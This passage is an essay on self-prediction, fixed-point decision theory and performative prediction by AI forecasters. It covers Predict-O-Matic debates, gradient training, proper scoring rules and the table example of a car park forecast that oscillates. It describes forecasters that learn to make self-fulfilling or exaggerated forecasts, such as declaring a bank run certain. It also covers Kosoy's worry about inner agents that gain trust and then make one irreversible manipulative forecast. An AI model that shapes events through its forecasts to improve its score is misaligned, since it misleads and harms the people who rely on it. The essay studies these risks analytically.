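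These examples make the gaps less alarming, but they don't show that deliberation has to produce a gap. Miss Marple's 75% is out of date because it doesn't reflect evidence she now has. A diner who has ordered the same dish for years may have no new evidence when he opens the menu, and his record is as informative as before. Liu and Price allow that a model could keep the old figure and flag it as under review. They regard whether to call that figure a credence as a question of terminology.

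Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, gives a stronger case for keeping the prediction. She distinguishes the question of whether you *will* do something, which you answer from evidence, from *whether to* do it, which you answer by weighing reasons for and against. Suppose your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement completely. You are now certain that you will, but you haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to. You can work your way to the decision while still believing her prediction, and each step will, if anything, confirm it.

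Hieronymi adds that an outcome can be certain and still depend on your decision, or uncertain and not depend on it. If you have a 30% risk of developing a genetic illness and nothing you do can change that, it makes no sense to decide whether to fall ill. But it would be unreasonable not to decide whether to have a child, even if you are certain that you will. This contradicts even the milder version of the thesis. Levi's definition of an option seems too narrow. He could insist that staying childless is no longer an option once you are certain you will have a child, but you would still have a decision to make.

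### Predicting one's own bad conduct

Most self-forecasts that people use in planning concern later choices, which Levi's argument doesn't cover. The worry about these forecasts is bad faith. White describes a man who has come into money and says that he will probably gamble it away. The man agrees that he ought to save it, but he talks about his future conduct as something to speculate about rather than decide.

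White nevertheless thinks that it can be prudent to predict one's own failures. Suppose you would like to call your mother on Mother's Day but, judging by past calls, you will probably say something cruel. You could email instead. If a kind call is worth 10, an email 4 and a cruel call −10, calling is better than emailing only if you have more than a 70% chance of staying kind. The philosopher Berislav Marušić would call it evasive to settle this from evidence, because doing so treats your manners as if they weren't up to you. White replies that you are only admitting that a resolution made now might not last through the call. You would still be responsible for anything cruel you said.

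People can also use calculations like this to excuse too much. White imagines Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he reveals it now, when it will make him popular. White objects that Pierre's wish to be popular was never a good enough reason to betray his friend, and expecting to betray him eventually doesn't make it one. Your wish to spare your mother's feelings is different, because it favours the kind call as well as the email. White would accept Pierre's telling the secret now if Pierre did it to avoid blurting it out later, when it would do his friend much more harm.

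The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* claims that weakness of will should not exist in anyone who can predict himself well enough. A commenter objects that someone may know exactly what he will do and still wish he would do something else. Pierre seems to be such a person. Hieronymi likewise thinks that Pierre's weakness is no more puzzling because it is predictable, and attributes it to a fault in his reasons, not his forecast.

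### FixDT and the arm that follows a belief

In Joyce's model a decision still causes an act, whereas Abram Demski's *FixDT* (fixed-point decision theory) describes an agent with no separate list of actions. The agent has only probabilities, and some parts of the world respond to them. It models this response as a function that takes a whole set of probabilities and returns another. The agent must settle on a fixed point, which is a set that the function returns unchanged. If there are several, it picks the one with the highest expected utility.

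A reviewer of the post gives the example of an arm that goes up whenever the agent believes it will. Let p be a robot's probability that its arm will go up, and suppose the arm then goes up with probability f(p) = ½ + ½∛(2p − 1), a function the reviewer uses for a similar case. The fixed points are 0, ½ and 1. Suppose also that the robot wants a cup from a high shelf, and getting it is worth 10. These beliefs then have expected values of 0, 5 and 10, so the robot settles on being certain that its arm will go up, and the arm goes up. The robot can't get the cup by believing that the cup will float down, because that belief wouldn't make it happen.

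The robot first has to learn that its arm responds to its beliefs, and Demski doubts that it always can. It observes only whether the arm went up, never the probability f(p). Suppose it gives equal weight to the true function and to a pessimistic one, on which the arm's chance of going up is half the probability the robot assigns to it. At p = 1, the two functions average 0.75, so p = 1 is no longer a fixed point. The only fixed point left is 0, where the robot expects the arm to stay down and it does. Both hypotheses predicted this, so neither gains weight, and the robot never learns that it could have raised its arm.

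Learning works better near an attracting fixed point, where a belief close to the point produces a frequency even closer to it. With the arm described above, a belief of 0.9 makes the arm go up about 96% of the time. Hypotheses that predicted a higher figure gain credit, and the robot's belief moves towards 1. Suppose an engineer rewires the arm so that f(p) = ½ + ½(2p − 1)³. The fixed points are the same, but a belief of 0.9 now makes the arm go up only about 76% of the time, and a belief of 0.76 only about 57%. Experience drives the robot's belief towards ½, so it can't learn to raise its arm reliably, although it would still do so if it were certain that the arm would go up. Demski infers that perhaps only attracting fixed points are learnable, which he offers as a reason for pessimism, not as a proof.

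The reviewer doesn't see what is so bad about using only attracting fixed points, and sketches how an agent could learn which of two devices it controls when the other behaves like a fair coin. This may be good enough for an arm, but it is more worrying when other people react to the beliefs. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs and finds that about 5% more occur than it forecasts. Honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, and the runs keep increasing. The network could lower its figures by 10%, but viewers might notice and add the 10% back.

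An engineer could also try to make the arm easier to learn. If the arm copied the robot's probability, every belief would be a fixed point and none would be attracting. If it shifted the probability towards the better outcome, good actions would become learnable, but Demski objects that the arm would then be making part of the decision. So whether something is called an intention or a belief can matter in practice. A robot whose intentions directly control its arm can raise it without knowing how the connection works, but a FixDT robot has to discover that its belief is self-fulfilling before it can use that belief to raise the arm.

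### Steam and the procrastination problem

Demski's *Steam*, which he describes as informal and speculative, applies a similar idea to longer projects. A plan gains or loses "steam", which in his simplest model is the agent's own probability of carrying it out. Each time you resist a cookie, you get evidence that you are someone who resists cookies. Someone who is good at puzzles but believes she is bad at them will rarely solve one, because she expects more effort to achieve nothing and gives up early. Her self-forecast matters because it affects whether she keeps trying.

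Being certain that you will act later can also remove your reason to act now, so you may never act. This is called the procrastination problem. Suppose fixing a leaking tap is worth 100 to you whenever you do it, and a free evening is worth 1. If you are certain that you will fix the tap tomorrow, waiting is worth 101 and fixing it tonight is worth 100, so you wait. Tomorrow you can reason the same way and put it off again.

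Some doubt about whether you will fix the tap later would solve the problem. If q is the probability that you will, waiting is worth 1 + 100q, which is less than 100 when q is below 99%. Demski suggests treating steam as a finite resource, so that you can't count on having enough of it tomorrow. Learning from experience might also create doubt, since three weeks of dripping is good evidence that q is below 99%.

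### Outputs that are chosen

A diner can guess that he will order the rellenos and then make the guess true by ordering them. His forecast may be perfect even if he knows little about his own tastes, because it works as a promise. A logical inductor's price for a digit of π is also an output, but the inductor doesn't choose the price for its effects, so a guess about it can be right only if it matches the result of the calculation.

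This makes it harder to test what a chooser knows about himself. If someone pays the diner for predicting his order correctly, he can earn the money by ordering whatever he predicted. A fair test would have to keep the prediction from influencing the order, as Rabinowicz's forgotten bet does. Forecasts can be chosen in this sense too. If a newspaper's editors have two accurate forecasts of a bank run, they may print the lower one to protect depositors. Someone trying to predict which figure they will print should then ask what the editors want to happen to the bank.

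## What happens when a forecast changes too fast to learn about

Most forecasters compute an answer rather than choosing which accurate forecast to give, as a newspaper's editors can. They have to learn from experience what sort of answers they give, and that experience can go out of date. In an October 2019 comment under Maxwell's post, Demski suggested that the Predict-O-Matic might be fairly good at predicting itself even if its answers weren't stable, as long as they shifted in predictable directions. But if the shifts became large enough, or if the output began to anticipate its own shifts, "it has to stop knowing its own output in so much detail", because the output would be changing too fast to learn about. He added that the machine might still know a lot about its output.

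This is a remark in a discussion, not a theorem. Demski gave no model and didn't say how large the shift must be. Simple arithmetic, which is not Demski's, can illustrate when the claim holds but doesn't prove it.

### A self-model that lags behind

Suppose a program predicts its next output by keeping a running estimate. After each output, it moves the estimate a fraction η of the way towards that output. If η is 0.1, an estimate of 0.40 becomes 0.41 after an output of 0.50.

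Now let the outputs rise by v each round, and let g be the gap between a new output and the estimate. The update shrinks the gap to (1 − η)g, and the next rise adds v, so the next gap is (1 − η)g + v. The gap stops changing when g = (1 − η)g + v, which gives g = v/η.

With η = 0.1 and a drift of 0.01 per round, the estimate ends up 0.1 behind. With a drift of 0.05 the lag would approach 0.5, half the range of probabilities, but a probability can rise by 0.05 for only 20 rounds. If the output starts at 0 and the estimate starts out correct, the lag is about 0.44 when the output reaches 1. The lag v/η is the distance the output moves in 1/η rounds, so with η = 0.1 the estimate ends up about ten rounds out of date whatever the drift. How much this matters depends on how far the output moves in that time.

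A larger η shortens the lag but makes the estimate noisier. Suppose the outputs also scatter around their rising trend with a standard deviation of 0.1, because the questions differ a little from round to round. At η = 1, the estimate is just the last output, including its scatter. If the drift is 0.01, the typical error in estimating the trend is about 0.10 both at η = 0.1, where nearly all of it comes from lag, and at η = 1, where nearly all of it comes from noise. The error is smallest, about 0.05, when η is near 0.3. If the drift is 0.05, the error is about 0.10 even at the best η.

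*Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) gives a general version of this trade-off for algorithms that track a moving target. With a constant learning rate η, the expected squared error shrinks until it reaches ησ²/μ + (Δ/μη)², where σ² is the variance of the noise, Δ is the drift per step, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If μ is 1, the second term is the square of the lag v/η. Raising η shrinks that term but enlarges the first, so adjusting η cannot make the total arbitrarily small.

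The formula also implies that, as long as the drift is small compared with the noise, a forecaster that always picks the best η will see its typical error double when the drift becomes eight times as large. Its knowledge of its own output therefore loses detail gradually rather than suddenly disappearing at some speed, which fits Demski's wording.

### Extrapolating the trend

A constant lag is easy to correct. If the estimate has been 0.1 too low for fifty rounds, the program can add 0.1 to it, or it can measure the trend and extrapolate. This is presumably why Demski accepted that a forecaster could know outputs that shift in predictable directions. However, extrapolation amplifies noise. A line through the last two outputs, each with a scatter of 0.1, predicts the next trend value with a typical error of about 0.22. Fitting the line to more outputs reduces this error if the trend lasts.

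Extrapolating a forecaster's outputs becomes unreliable when the forecaster starts using the extrapolation to produce them. In Demski's example, a news network's viewers always cause slightly more bank runs than it forecasts. If the excess is two percentage points, the true frequency after a forecast of p is f(p) = p + 0.02, up to a maximum of 1. A network that announces the previous week's true frequency each week will then raise its forecast by 0.02 a week, so anyone who has seen 0.32 and 0.34 can guess that the next forecast will be 0.36.

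Suppose the network then builds this guess into its forecasting program. Announcing 0.36 would make the true chance 0.38, so the program announces 0.38. This is 0.02 above the guess, and it makes the latest weekly rise 0.04 instead of 0.02. Extrapolating again gives 0.42, so the program announces 0.44. Its forecasts run 0.34, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.62, 0.74, 0.88, and reach 1 in the seventh week. Without the extrapolation they would have taken 33 weeks.

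Each of these guesses is 0.02 too low until the forecasts reach 1. Adding 0.02 to the guess doesn't help, because the output then also rises by 0.02. The error is small only because the viewers' overreaction is small. The trend changes more, although it was steady until the program began to rely on it.

Something similar may happen in stock markets. *Stock Market Volatility and Learning* (Adam, Marcet and Nicolini, 2016) models investors who learn how prices behave by watching past prices. The investors' learning gives prices momentum and later a tendency to fall back. The model produces realistic volatility even though its investors depart only slightly from rational expectations. A trend measured before investors began to extrapolate it would be a poor guide to prices afterwards.

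### Levels of anticipation

The network's program makes one guess a week and responds to it once. A forecaster could repeat this many times within a single calculation: guess its output, work out what would happen if it announced that guess, use the result as its next guess, and so on. Each repetition is one level of anticipation. In a later comment, Demski described a forecaster that partly foresees its own corrections and so "jumps ahead", so that more of the settling happens inside the calculation and less in the world. He warned that this haphazard process has much weaker guarantees than a deliberate search for a fixed point.

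Maxwell's follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes how such levels could arise by accident. A machine that simulates itself in full would normally run out of computing power. But if it underestimates how much power it has, it simulates a weaker machine, which makes the same mistake and simulates a weaker one still. The first machine to crash may then be near the bottom of the stack. The machine above it predicts what the world will do after a crash, the next one up predicts how the world will respond to that prediction, and so on to the top. Maxwell concluded that every layer takes the forecast one step closer to a fixed point.

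For the radio station's petrol forecast, where f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, he is right. Each level halves the output's distance from 0.6. From a first guess of 0.4, ten levels bring the output to 0.5998, and an eleventh would change it by about 0.0001, so the forecaster can lose count of its levels and still know its output almost exactly. Demski's second condition therefore seems too broad, because here the forecaster knows its output better as a result of the output anticipating itself.

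Things are different when people react strongly against the forecast. Suppose a tourist office announces the chance that a small beach car park will be full by ten o'clock, and drivers stay away when that chance seems high. If the office announces p, the actual chance is f(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p, cut off at 0 and 1. A forecast of one sixth or less attracts so many drivers that the car park is certain to fill, and a forecast of five sixths or more keeps so many away that it can't. The only accurate forecast is 0.5. Starting from the same first guess of 0.4, the two calculations run as follows.

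| Level | Petrol shortage | Car park |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.8375 |
| 4 | 0.5875 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5938 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5969 | 0 |

In the car park column, each new guess falls on the opposite side of 0.5 from the previous one and is 1.5 times as far from 0.5, until the guesses reach the cut-offs. From level 4 onwards, the answer is 0 at every even level and 1 at every odd one. To know its output, the forecaster has to know whether the last level it computes will be even or odd, so an error of one level reverses the answer. The number of levels could depend on the deadline, on what else the computer is running, or, in Maxwell's stack, on which machine crashes first. Even perfect knowledge of the drivers wouldn't tell the forecaster how many levels it will compute. Computing one more level as a check doesn't help, because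 the check always contradicts the answer.

Maxwell's conclusion about the layers therefore needs a condition. The levels approach the fixed point if the response function's slope stays between −1 and 1, which is the same condition that determines whether repeated retraining converges. In the car park example the slope is −1.5, so the condition fails.

The car park question isn't hard in itself. A forecaster that solved p = 1.25 − 1.5p, or kept halving the interval that must contain the answer, would announce 0.5 and could know in advance that it would. In a reply to a commenter on his follow-up, Maxwell described another method that would work, beam search, in which a program keeps many candidate stories at once and discards the least plausible. If each candidate contains a different forecast, the program discards those whose forecasts turn out false, leaving only self-consistent ones. With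 candidates at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, only 0.5 would remain. In the same reply, Maxwell became less sure about a program that revises a single story bit by bit. Correcting the forecast to fit the events may spoil the events, and vice versa, as happens to the tourist office.

An output becomes hard to know when it responds strongly against the forecast and the forecasting method keeps jumping all the way to the latest answer. Second-order predictability alone doesn't make it unknowable. More accurate calculation doesn't help with a contrarian question, where even a logical inductor's price only hovers at the threshold.

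### How far a coherent forecast can move

The forecasts discussed so far changed because people reacted to them or because the forecaster kept adjusting to its own guesses. Coherent forecasts also change when news arrives. Under the martingale property, their expected change is zero, and the total amount they can move is limited.

Let p be today's forecast of some event and q tomorrow's, with E[q] = p, where E denotes the expected value. The expected squared change is then E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2p·E[q] + p² = E[q²] − p².

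One measure of uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the forecaster is certain either way. Its expected fall from today to tomorrow is p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = p − p² − p + E[q²] = E[q²] − p², which is also the expected squared movement. Adding up the daily movements shows that the expected total squared movement over any longer period equals the expected fall in uncertainty over that period. If the forecast starts at 0.5, this total is at most 0.25, and it is exactly 0.25 if the forecaster eventually learns the answer.

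*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turned this identity into a test of whether someone revises beliefs rationally. In an example from the 2019 working version, a person watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts the chance of two heads. Her forecast p starts at 25%, so p(1 − p) is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, her forecast drops to 0, and the squared movement is 1/16. If it is heads, her forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, and the squared movements add up to 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which equals the starting p(1 − p).

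From a start of 0.5, this limit allows an average of 100 revisions of five percentage points each, up or down. A single swing from 0 to 1 has a squared movement of 1, four times the expected total. If the tourist office published its successive levels as daily updates about the same morning, a reader could see that something was wrong without knowing anything about car parks.

A coherent forecast can look as if it is drifting. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. Suppose he has a 50% chance of getting through the remaining 100 days. Each quiet day raises his chances slightly, and if the gaffe never comes, the forecast climbs steadily to 100% with a total squared movement of only about 0.003. There is also a 0.7% chance each day that he makes a gaffe and the forecast falls to zero, which exactly offsets the expected gain from a quiet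 day. A self-model that has seen only quiet days and extrapolates from them will predict the direction of the next change correctly more than 99% of the time, but its predictions will be too high on average.

The identity applies only to revisions to a forecast of a single event. A program that answers a new question each day can jump from 0.1 to 0.9 and still be coherent. It has to predict its future outputs from the questions it will face, and the identity gives no information about those questions.

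### What people, an algorithm and a market do

Augenblick and Rabin's main test divides average squared movement by the average fall in uncertainty. A coherent forecaster should score about 1 over many revisions, and a score of 1.2 means 20% too much movement. The test doesn't require knowing what the right forecasts were.

Augenblick and Rabin first applied it to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The score was 1.20, and 64% of the forecasters changed their forecasts too much. The volunteers were paid for taking part, not for accuracy, so some may have been careless. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that random error could produce the result only if a forecast near 50% typically differed from the person's real belief by 13 percentage points, which they thought implausible.

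Their second case was FanGraphs, a baseball website whose algorithm updates the home team's chance of winning after every play. Over more than 11,000 games from 2006 to 2010, the algorithm scored 0.931, meaning its forecasts moved about 7% too little. This is possibly because it relies on how often teams in similar situations won over roughly the previous ten years, and the game has changed since. If a late lead is safer than it used to be, the algorithm will underestimate the leading team's chance of winning.

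Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came closest to coherence. Across 286,257 sporting events between 2006 and 2014, they scored 1.046, or 1.012 without the smallest trades. A price isn't anybody's belief, and Augenblick and Rabin treat the result as a joint test of whether the market is rational and whether its prices can stand for beliefs.

A score above 1 means that forecasts tend to move back towards 50%. This is the kind of predictable shift Demski had in mind, so its size matters for self-forecasting. The volunteers' movement exceeded their fall in uncertainty by 0.0137 per revision. A forecaster who always started from 80% would produce that excess if her next forecast were 2.3 points lower on average. Knowing about this drift would improve her guess about her next forecast only slightly. Most of the change she can't foresee probably comes from ordinary news.

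The test can miss a larger drift. Someone who raised every forecast from 50% to 75% would pass, because the test measures drift towards or away from 50% and can't register drift that starts at exactly 50%. A calibration check can also miss predictable drift. Suppose a forecaster receives a hint each day that is right three times in four, forgets all the earlier hints, and says 75% or 25% according to the latest one. She is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens three quarters of the time when she says 75%. But on a day when she says 75%, her expected forecast for the next day is only about 56%. Her forecasts will never settle, and anyone who knows her method can predict which way they are likely to move.

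Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) later found, in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. This may help explain the volunteers' result, if most of what they read about distant events was minor news. Not all markets are as orderly as Betfair. In *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, Augenblick and Lazarus (2023) inferred beliefs from the prices of stock index options and derived bounds on how much those beliefs should move, allowing for the way attitudes to risk distort the prices. The inferred beliefs routinely moved more than the bounds allowed.

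### Knowing a habit instead of a number

A self-model that is ten rounds out of date can still learn facts about the output that stay true for much longer than ten rounds. If the output rises by 0.01 per round, it takes thirty rounds to cross a band 0.3 wide, so "between 0.4 and 0.7" may be a useful self-forecast even though the exact figure has changed. At 0.05 per round, the output crosses the same band in six rounds, so the self-forecast has to be vaguer. The tourist office's forecaster may be able to predict that it will announce either 0 or 1, which rules out nearly every possible output but leaves open whether drivers should set out.

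Some evidence suggests that people have stable habits of this sort. In Augenblick and Rabin's data, volunteers who revised their forecasts too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. The correlation was 0.23 overall and 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average. The volunteers couldn't have known what news was coming, but an active forecaster could have learned from her record that she tends to revise too much. If she then made smaller revisions, her forecasts would improve and the record would no longer describe how she forecasts.

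Bunthut's paperclip example relies on a crude self-model of this kind. He commented that "by believing it is simple, it becomes simple". In the car park example, suppose the tourist office's machine believes that the box on the desk always shows 50%. It calculates that drivers would then fill the car park half the time, so it announces 50% and the belief is true. If it believes that the box always shows 40%, it announces 65% every time, so the belief is false. A crude self-model can make the output simple by itself, but it is true only if the value it predicts is a fixed point.

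What happens next depends on how quickly the machine corrects its belief. If it switches at once to believing that the box says 65%, it announces 27.5%, and soon alternates between 0 and 1. If it moves only a tenth of the way towards each new output, its belief goes from 0.4 to 0.425 to 0.444, while its output goes from 0.65 to 0.613 to 0.584. The gap between them shrinks by a quarter each round, and after ten rounds the output is within a percentage point of 0.5. The same self-model, with η = 0.1, fell far behind a drifting output, but here its slowness lets the output settle. In this example, the output would eventually settle with any η below 0.8.

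Consulting a forecaster can also make people's behaviour simpler. Demski imagined someone who often asks the machine what they will do, and who tends to do what it predicts if they can see how. This makes their behaviour a little more regular. The machine's predictions then settle on the patterns that work best as suggestions, which makes the behaviour more regular still. The person and the machine eventually reach a fixed point, though neither is searching for one.

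Experiments suggest that learning to predict itself can make a neural network simpler. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024) reports on networks that learned one of three classification tasks while also learning to predict their own internal states. In every case, self-prediction made the networks significantly less complex. For instance, their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fell within a narrower range. The more the training rewarded self-prediction, the larger the effect. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives the proposed explanation that simpler internal states are easier to predict, so a network that learns to predict itself also learns to simplify itself.

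This is related to Bunthut's idea, but his machine becomes simple because it uses a simple belief when it computes its answer, whereas training directly rewards the networks for being easy to predict. The networks also had to predict their current internal states, not a later forecast. Rewarding predictability could go too far, since the easiest forecaster to predict is one that answers 50% to every question.

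*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) gives the self-model a different target. Its networks learn to predict how their function would change if one or more of their internal components were altered, and the main test uses alterations they haven't seen. For a forecaster whose output keeps changing, this knowledge might stay useful longer than a record of past answers. The news network's old trend became useless once the program started to extrapolate it, but a self-model that could predict the effect of adding the extrapolation would have predicted the new trend.

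## Whether training makes a forecaster take account of its own influence

Those experiments rewarded a forecaster for predicting itself, but most developers train a forecaster to predict the world. It may or may not learn along the way that its forecasts affect what it predicts. Commenters on Maxwell's 2019 post about the Predict-O-Matic argued at length about whether it would.

### Would a simple model merge with its self-model?

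Maxwell's dualist forecaster treats itself like any other object and looks for fixed points only if somebody builds that step in. In the comments, he defended this by pointing out that the data a model learns from usually isn't about the model. People have brains but aren't born knowing neuroscience, and a forecaster would likewise have to learn about itself by observation.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that machine learning favours simple models, meaning ones with short descriptions. If the data contains enough information about the forecaster, the forecaster has to model itself. It then holds the same information twice, in the machinery that makes its forecasts and in the part of its world model that describes a machine making those forecasts. A single mechanism for both would be simpler, so Hubinger expected training to merge them.

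Maxwell compared this to expecting a file-compression program to compress its own source code unusually well because it "already knows about itself". He added that a forecaster can't merge two things until it recognises them as the same. For example, someone who keeps seeing staplers around an office may assume they all work alike without concluding that they are one stapler that people keep moving. Hubinger answered that in a network such as the early language model GPT-2, training produces almost all the forecasting machinery, so the preference for simplicity applies to that machinery too.

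Hubinger seems right about GPT-2, but the merger might achieve less than he supposed. A network that runs for a fixed number of steps can't run a complete copy of itself within those steps. It could, however, use a provisional answer from halfway through its calculation as its guess about what the box on the desk will output, which would take little extra computation. Whether it learns to use this guess to find self-consistent forecasts depends on what training rewards.

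### Fixed data and influenced data

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought he and Maxwell were imagining different kinds of training. In one kind, developers collect a fixed set of past situations and their outcomes, such as ten years of petrol deliveries and the shortages that followed. They compare the model's forecasts with these records and adjust the model to reduce its errors. The forecasts can't change the records, so allowing for listeners' reactions doesn't make the model's forecasts more accurate in training.

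In the other kind of training, the radio station broadcasts each forecast, waits a week, and trains the model on what happened. Each forecast therefore helps cause the outcome it is compared with. Finnveden expected this training to favour models that find fixed points, because those models' forecasts come true. He also thought developers might switch to it without noticing. Predicting next week and then correcting the error looks like ordinary training, even though the forecast is now partly an action.

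Maxwell objected that gradient descent wouldn't account for a forecast's effect on the outcome, because each step treats the outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. Treutlein and Hudson's later analysis, *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, suggests that both men were partly right, since there is more than one way to learn from outcomes that the forecast influences.

When a forecast p is trained on the squared error (p − y)², where y is 1 if there is a shortage and 0 if there isn't, each gradient step treats y as a fixed number and moves p towards it. Under the station's response function, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, a forecast of 0.2 leads to a shortage 40% of the time. If each step covers a tenth of the distance to y, that forecast rises to 0.22 on average. The average movement is zero only at the fixed point, 0.6, so the forecasts settle around it. Treutlein and Hudson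 describe this as a stop-gradient, because the calculation of the step leaves out f, the forecast's effect on the outcome.

The station could instead try many different forecasts, record the error that follows each, and keep the forecast with the lowest average. This method takes account of the forecast's effect on the outcome. The expected squared error of announcing p is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p², which simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, so the best-scoring forecast is 1. The accurate forecast, 0.6, has an expected error of 0.24. Announcing 1 raises the true chance to 0.8 and lowers the expected error to 0.2. The station would need roughly 400 trials of each forecast to distinguish this difference from random variation, but a system that makes millions of forecasts could easily detect it. Treutlein and Hudson note that policy gradients and Q-learning, two standard ways of training a system to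 choose rewarding actions, can reward influence in this way.

Finnveden was therefore right that influenced data matters, but such data doesn't always lead to fixed points. His test case was an algorithm that makes random changes in proportion to its errors, and he was fairly confident that it would end up looking for fixed points. If the changes are small, the algorithm spends more time where its errors are smaller. On the petrol question, it would spend about one and a half times as long near 1 as near 0, with no particular tendency towards 0.6.

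The station can do without a model of its listeners only because the same question comes up every week. When a question is new, the station has to predict how listeners will react to its forecast before announcing it, and training on data influenced by its announcements rewards it for learning to do that.

A model trained only on fixed data may still learn how people react. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that it could learn a good picture of the world and a habit of matching its forecasts to that picture. Once people start to act on its forecasts, the right forecast depends on the one it is about to announce, and the model will tend to adjust its forecast to match. This process can settle only at a fixed point, and it may never settle, as the tourist office's forecasts for the car park showed. Training on fixed data thus removes the reward for influencing events, but the model may still end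 up making self-fulfilling forecasts.

A forecaster trained on fixed data may also influence the data used to train later forecasters. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of the text its developers collected, much as another system might predict what a camera will show. That text is fixed during one training run, but the text collected for the next model may include what people wrote, and reports of what they did, after reading the previous model's output. A series of models can therefore behave like the station correcting itself week after week.

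Researchers call the study of such loops performative prediction. A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best forecast for the outcomes it produces, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected error when its effect on the outcome is included. For the petrol question, a forecast of 0.6 is stable and a forecast of 1 is optimal.

### Kosoy's example

A forecaster can also drift into self-fulfilling prophecies without any information about its own influence. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, gave an example in the same comments. She supposed that the machine makes a forecast by picking one outcome at random according to its probabilities. A machine asked to predict the next president's inauguration speech, for example, can't list a probability for every possible speech, and the single most probable speech would be no use because it might be very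 untypical.

Her simplified version has only two outcomes, A and B. When the machine forecasts A, A follows 99% of the time and B 1%. When it forecasts B, B always follows. The machine assumes that its forecasts have no effect and that each round is another toss of the same biased coin. It uses Bayes' rule to estimate the coin's chance of landing on A.

Let q be the machine's current estimate of the probability of A. It forecasts A in a fraction q of rounds, so A happens in a fraction 0.99q of rounds, slightly less often than estimated. The machine lowers q and forecasts A less often, and A then happens less often still. Only q = 0 matches the data the machine produces. Kosoy claims that the machine will end up forecasting B every time, provided it starts by giving some probability to every range of possible biases.

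This can take an extremely long time. If the machine begins by treating all biases as equally likely, its estimate still averages about 44% across many runs after a million rounds. Each new round changes the estimate less as the record grows, so halving that average would take about 10³⁰ times as many rounds. Until then, the machine's behaviour depends mostly on luck in the early rounds. A machine that always moves its estimate 1% of the way towards the latest outcome would halve the average in about 7,000 rounds.

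The result also depends on B being perfectly self-fulfilling. If A followed 2% of the forecasts of B, the estimate would stabilize where q = 0.99q + 0.02(1 − q), which gives q = 2/3. The machine would then forecast A, the slightly more reliable prophecy, two thirds of the time and B the rest. So Kosoy's example shows that a machine can make self-fulfilling forecasts without knowing about its influence, but a machine like hers settles completely on one prophecy only if that prophecy never fails.

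Kosoy raised a more speculative worry that some of such a learner's hypotheses could describe intelligent agents with aims of their own. Such an agent could forecast correctly for a long time to gain weight in the learner's beliefs, then make one forecast designed to have irreversible effects. The agent would be using the learner's influence even though the learner as a whole took no account of it. The two-outcome example doesn't show how likely this is.

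### Why an accurate forecast can score worse

Squared error is a proper scoring rule when the forecast has no effect on the event, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing the probability she believes. If the rule is strictly proper, every other announcement has a worse expected score. On the petrol question, where the forecast does affect the event, she does better by announcing 1 than by announcing the accurate 0.6.

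The expected squared error is the sum of (p − f(p))², which measures how wrong the forecast is, and f(p)(1 − f(p)), which measures how uncertain the event is. For a forecast of 0.6, these terms are 0 and 0.24, and for a forecast of 1, they are 0.04 and 0.16. An ordinary forecaster can't change the second term, but the station can reduce it by making a shortage more certain.

A forecaster has an especially strong incentive to exaggerate slightly. Moving the forecast from 0.6 to 0.62 raises the true chance to 0.61. The forecast is then wrong by one percentage point, which adds 0.0001 to the expected error, but the event is also less uncertain, which subtracts 0.0021, twenty-one times as much. At any fixed point, a small enough shift changes the inaccuracy much less than it changes the uncertainty, unless the forecast has no influence there or the probability is one half.

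No other strictly proper rule avoids this problem. For every such rule and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues show that there is a response function, with a slope below 1 and no other fixed point, for which some inaccurate forecast scores better. This happens because a proper rule has to give better-informed forecasts higher scores on average, so honest forecasts of nearly certain events score higher on average than honest forecasts of uncertain ones. They also show that if the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

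The newspaper's forecast of a bank run is a more worrying example. The accurate forecasts were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, with expected squared errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. But announcing a probability of 1 makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected squared error of 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. A system trained by trial and error to minimise squared error would therefore learn to announce that a run is certain.

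Hubinger and colleagues assume that a pure predictor is myopic, meaning it makes each output the best prediction it can and doesn't use early outputs to make later ones easier. This assumption would rule out a forecaster that destabilised the economy this year to make next year's questions simpler, but it wouldn't by itself rule out the bank forecast, because that forecast improves its score on the same question it answers.

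### How far the best-scoring forecast can stray

Oesterheld and colleagues bound the best-scoring forecast's error in terms of how strongly the forecast influences the event. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, if the slope of f never exceeds L in absolute value, the best-scoring forecast p differs from the true chance by at most L × |p − 0.5|, which is at most L/2. If L is also below 1, p differs from the fixed point by at most L/(1 − L) × |p − 0.5|.

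The following examples all have a straight-line response function whose fixed point is 60%, and differ only in the slope.

| Slope | Best-scoring forecast | True chance after it | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
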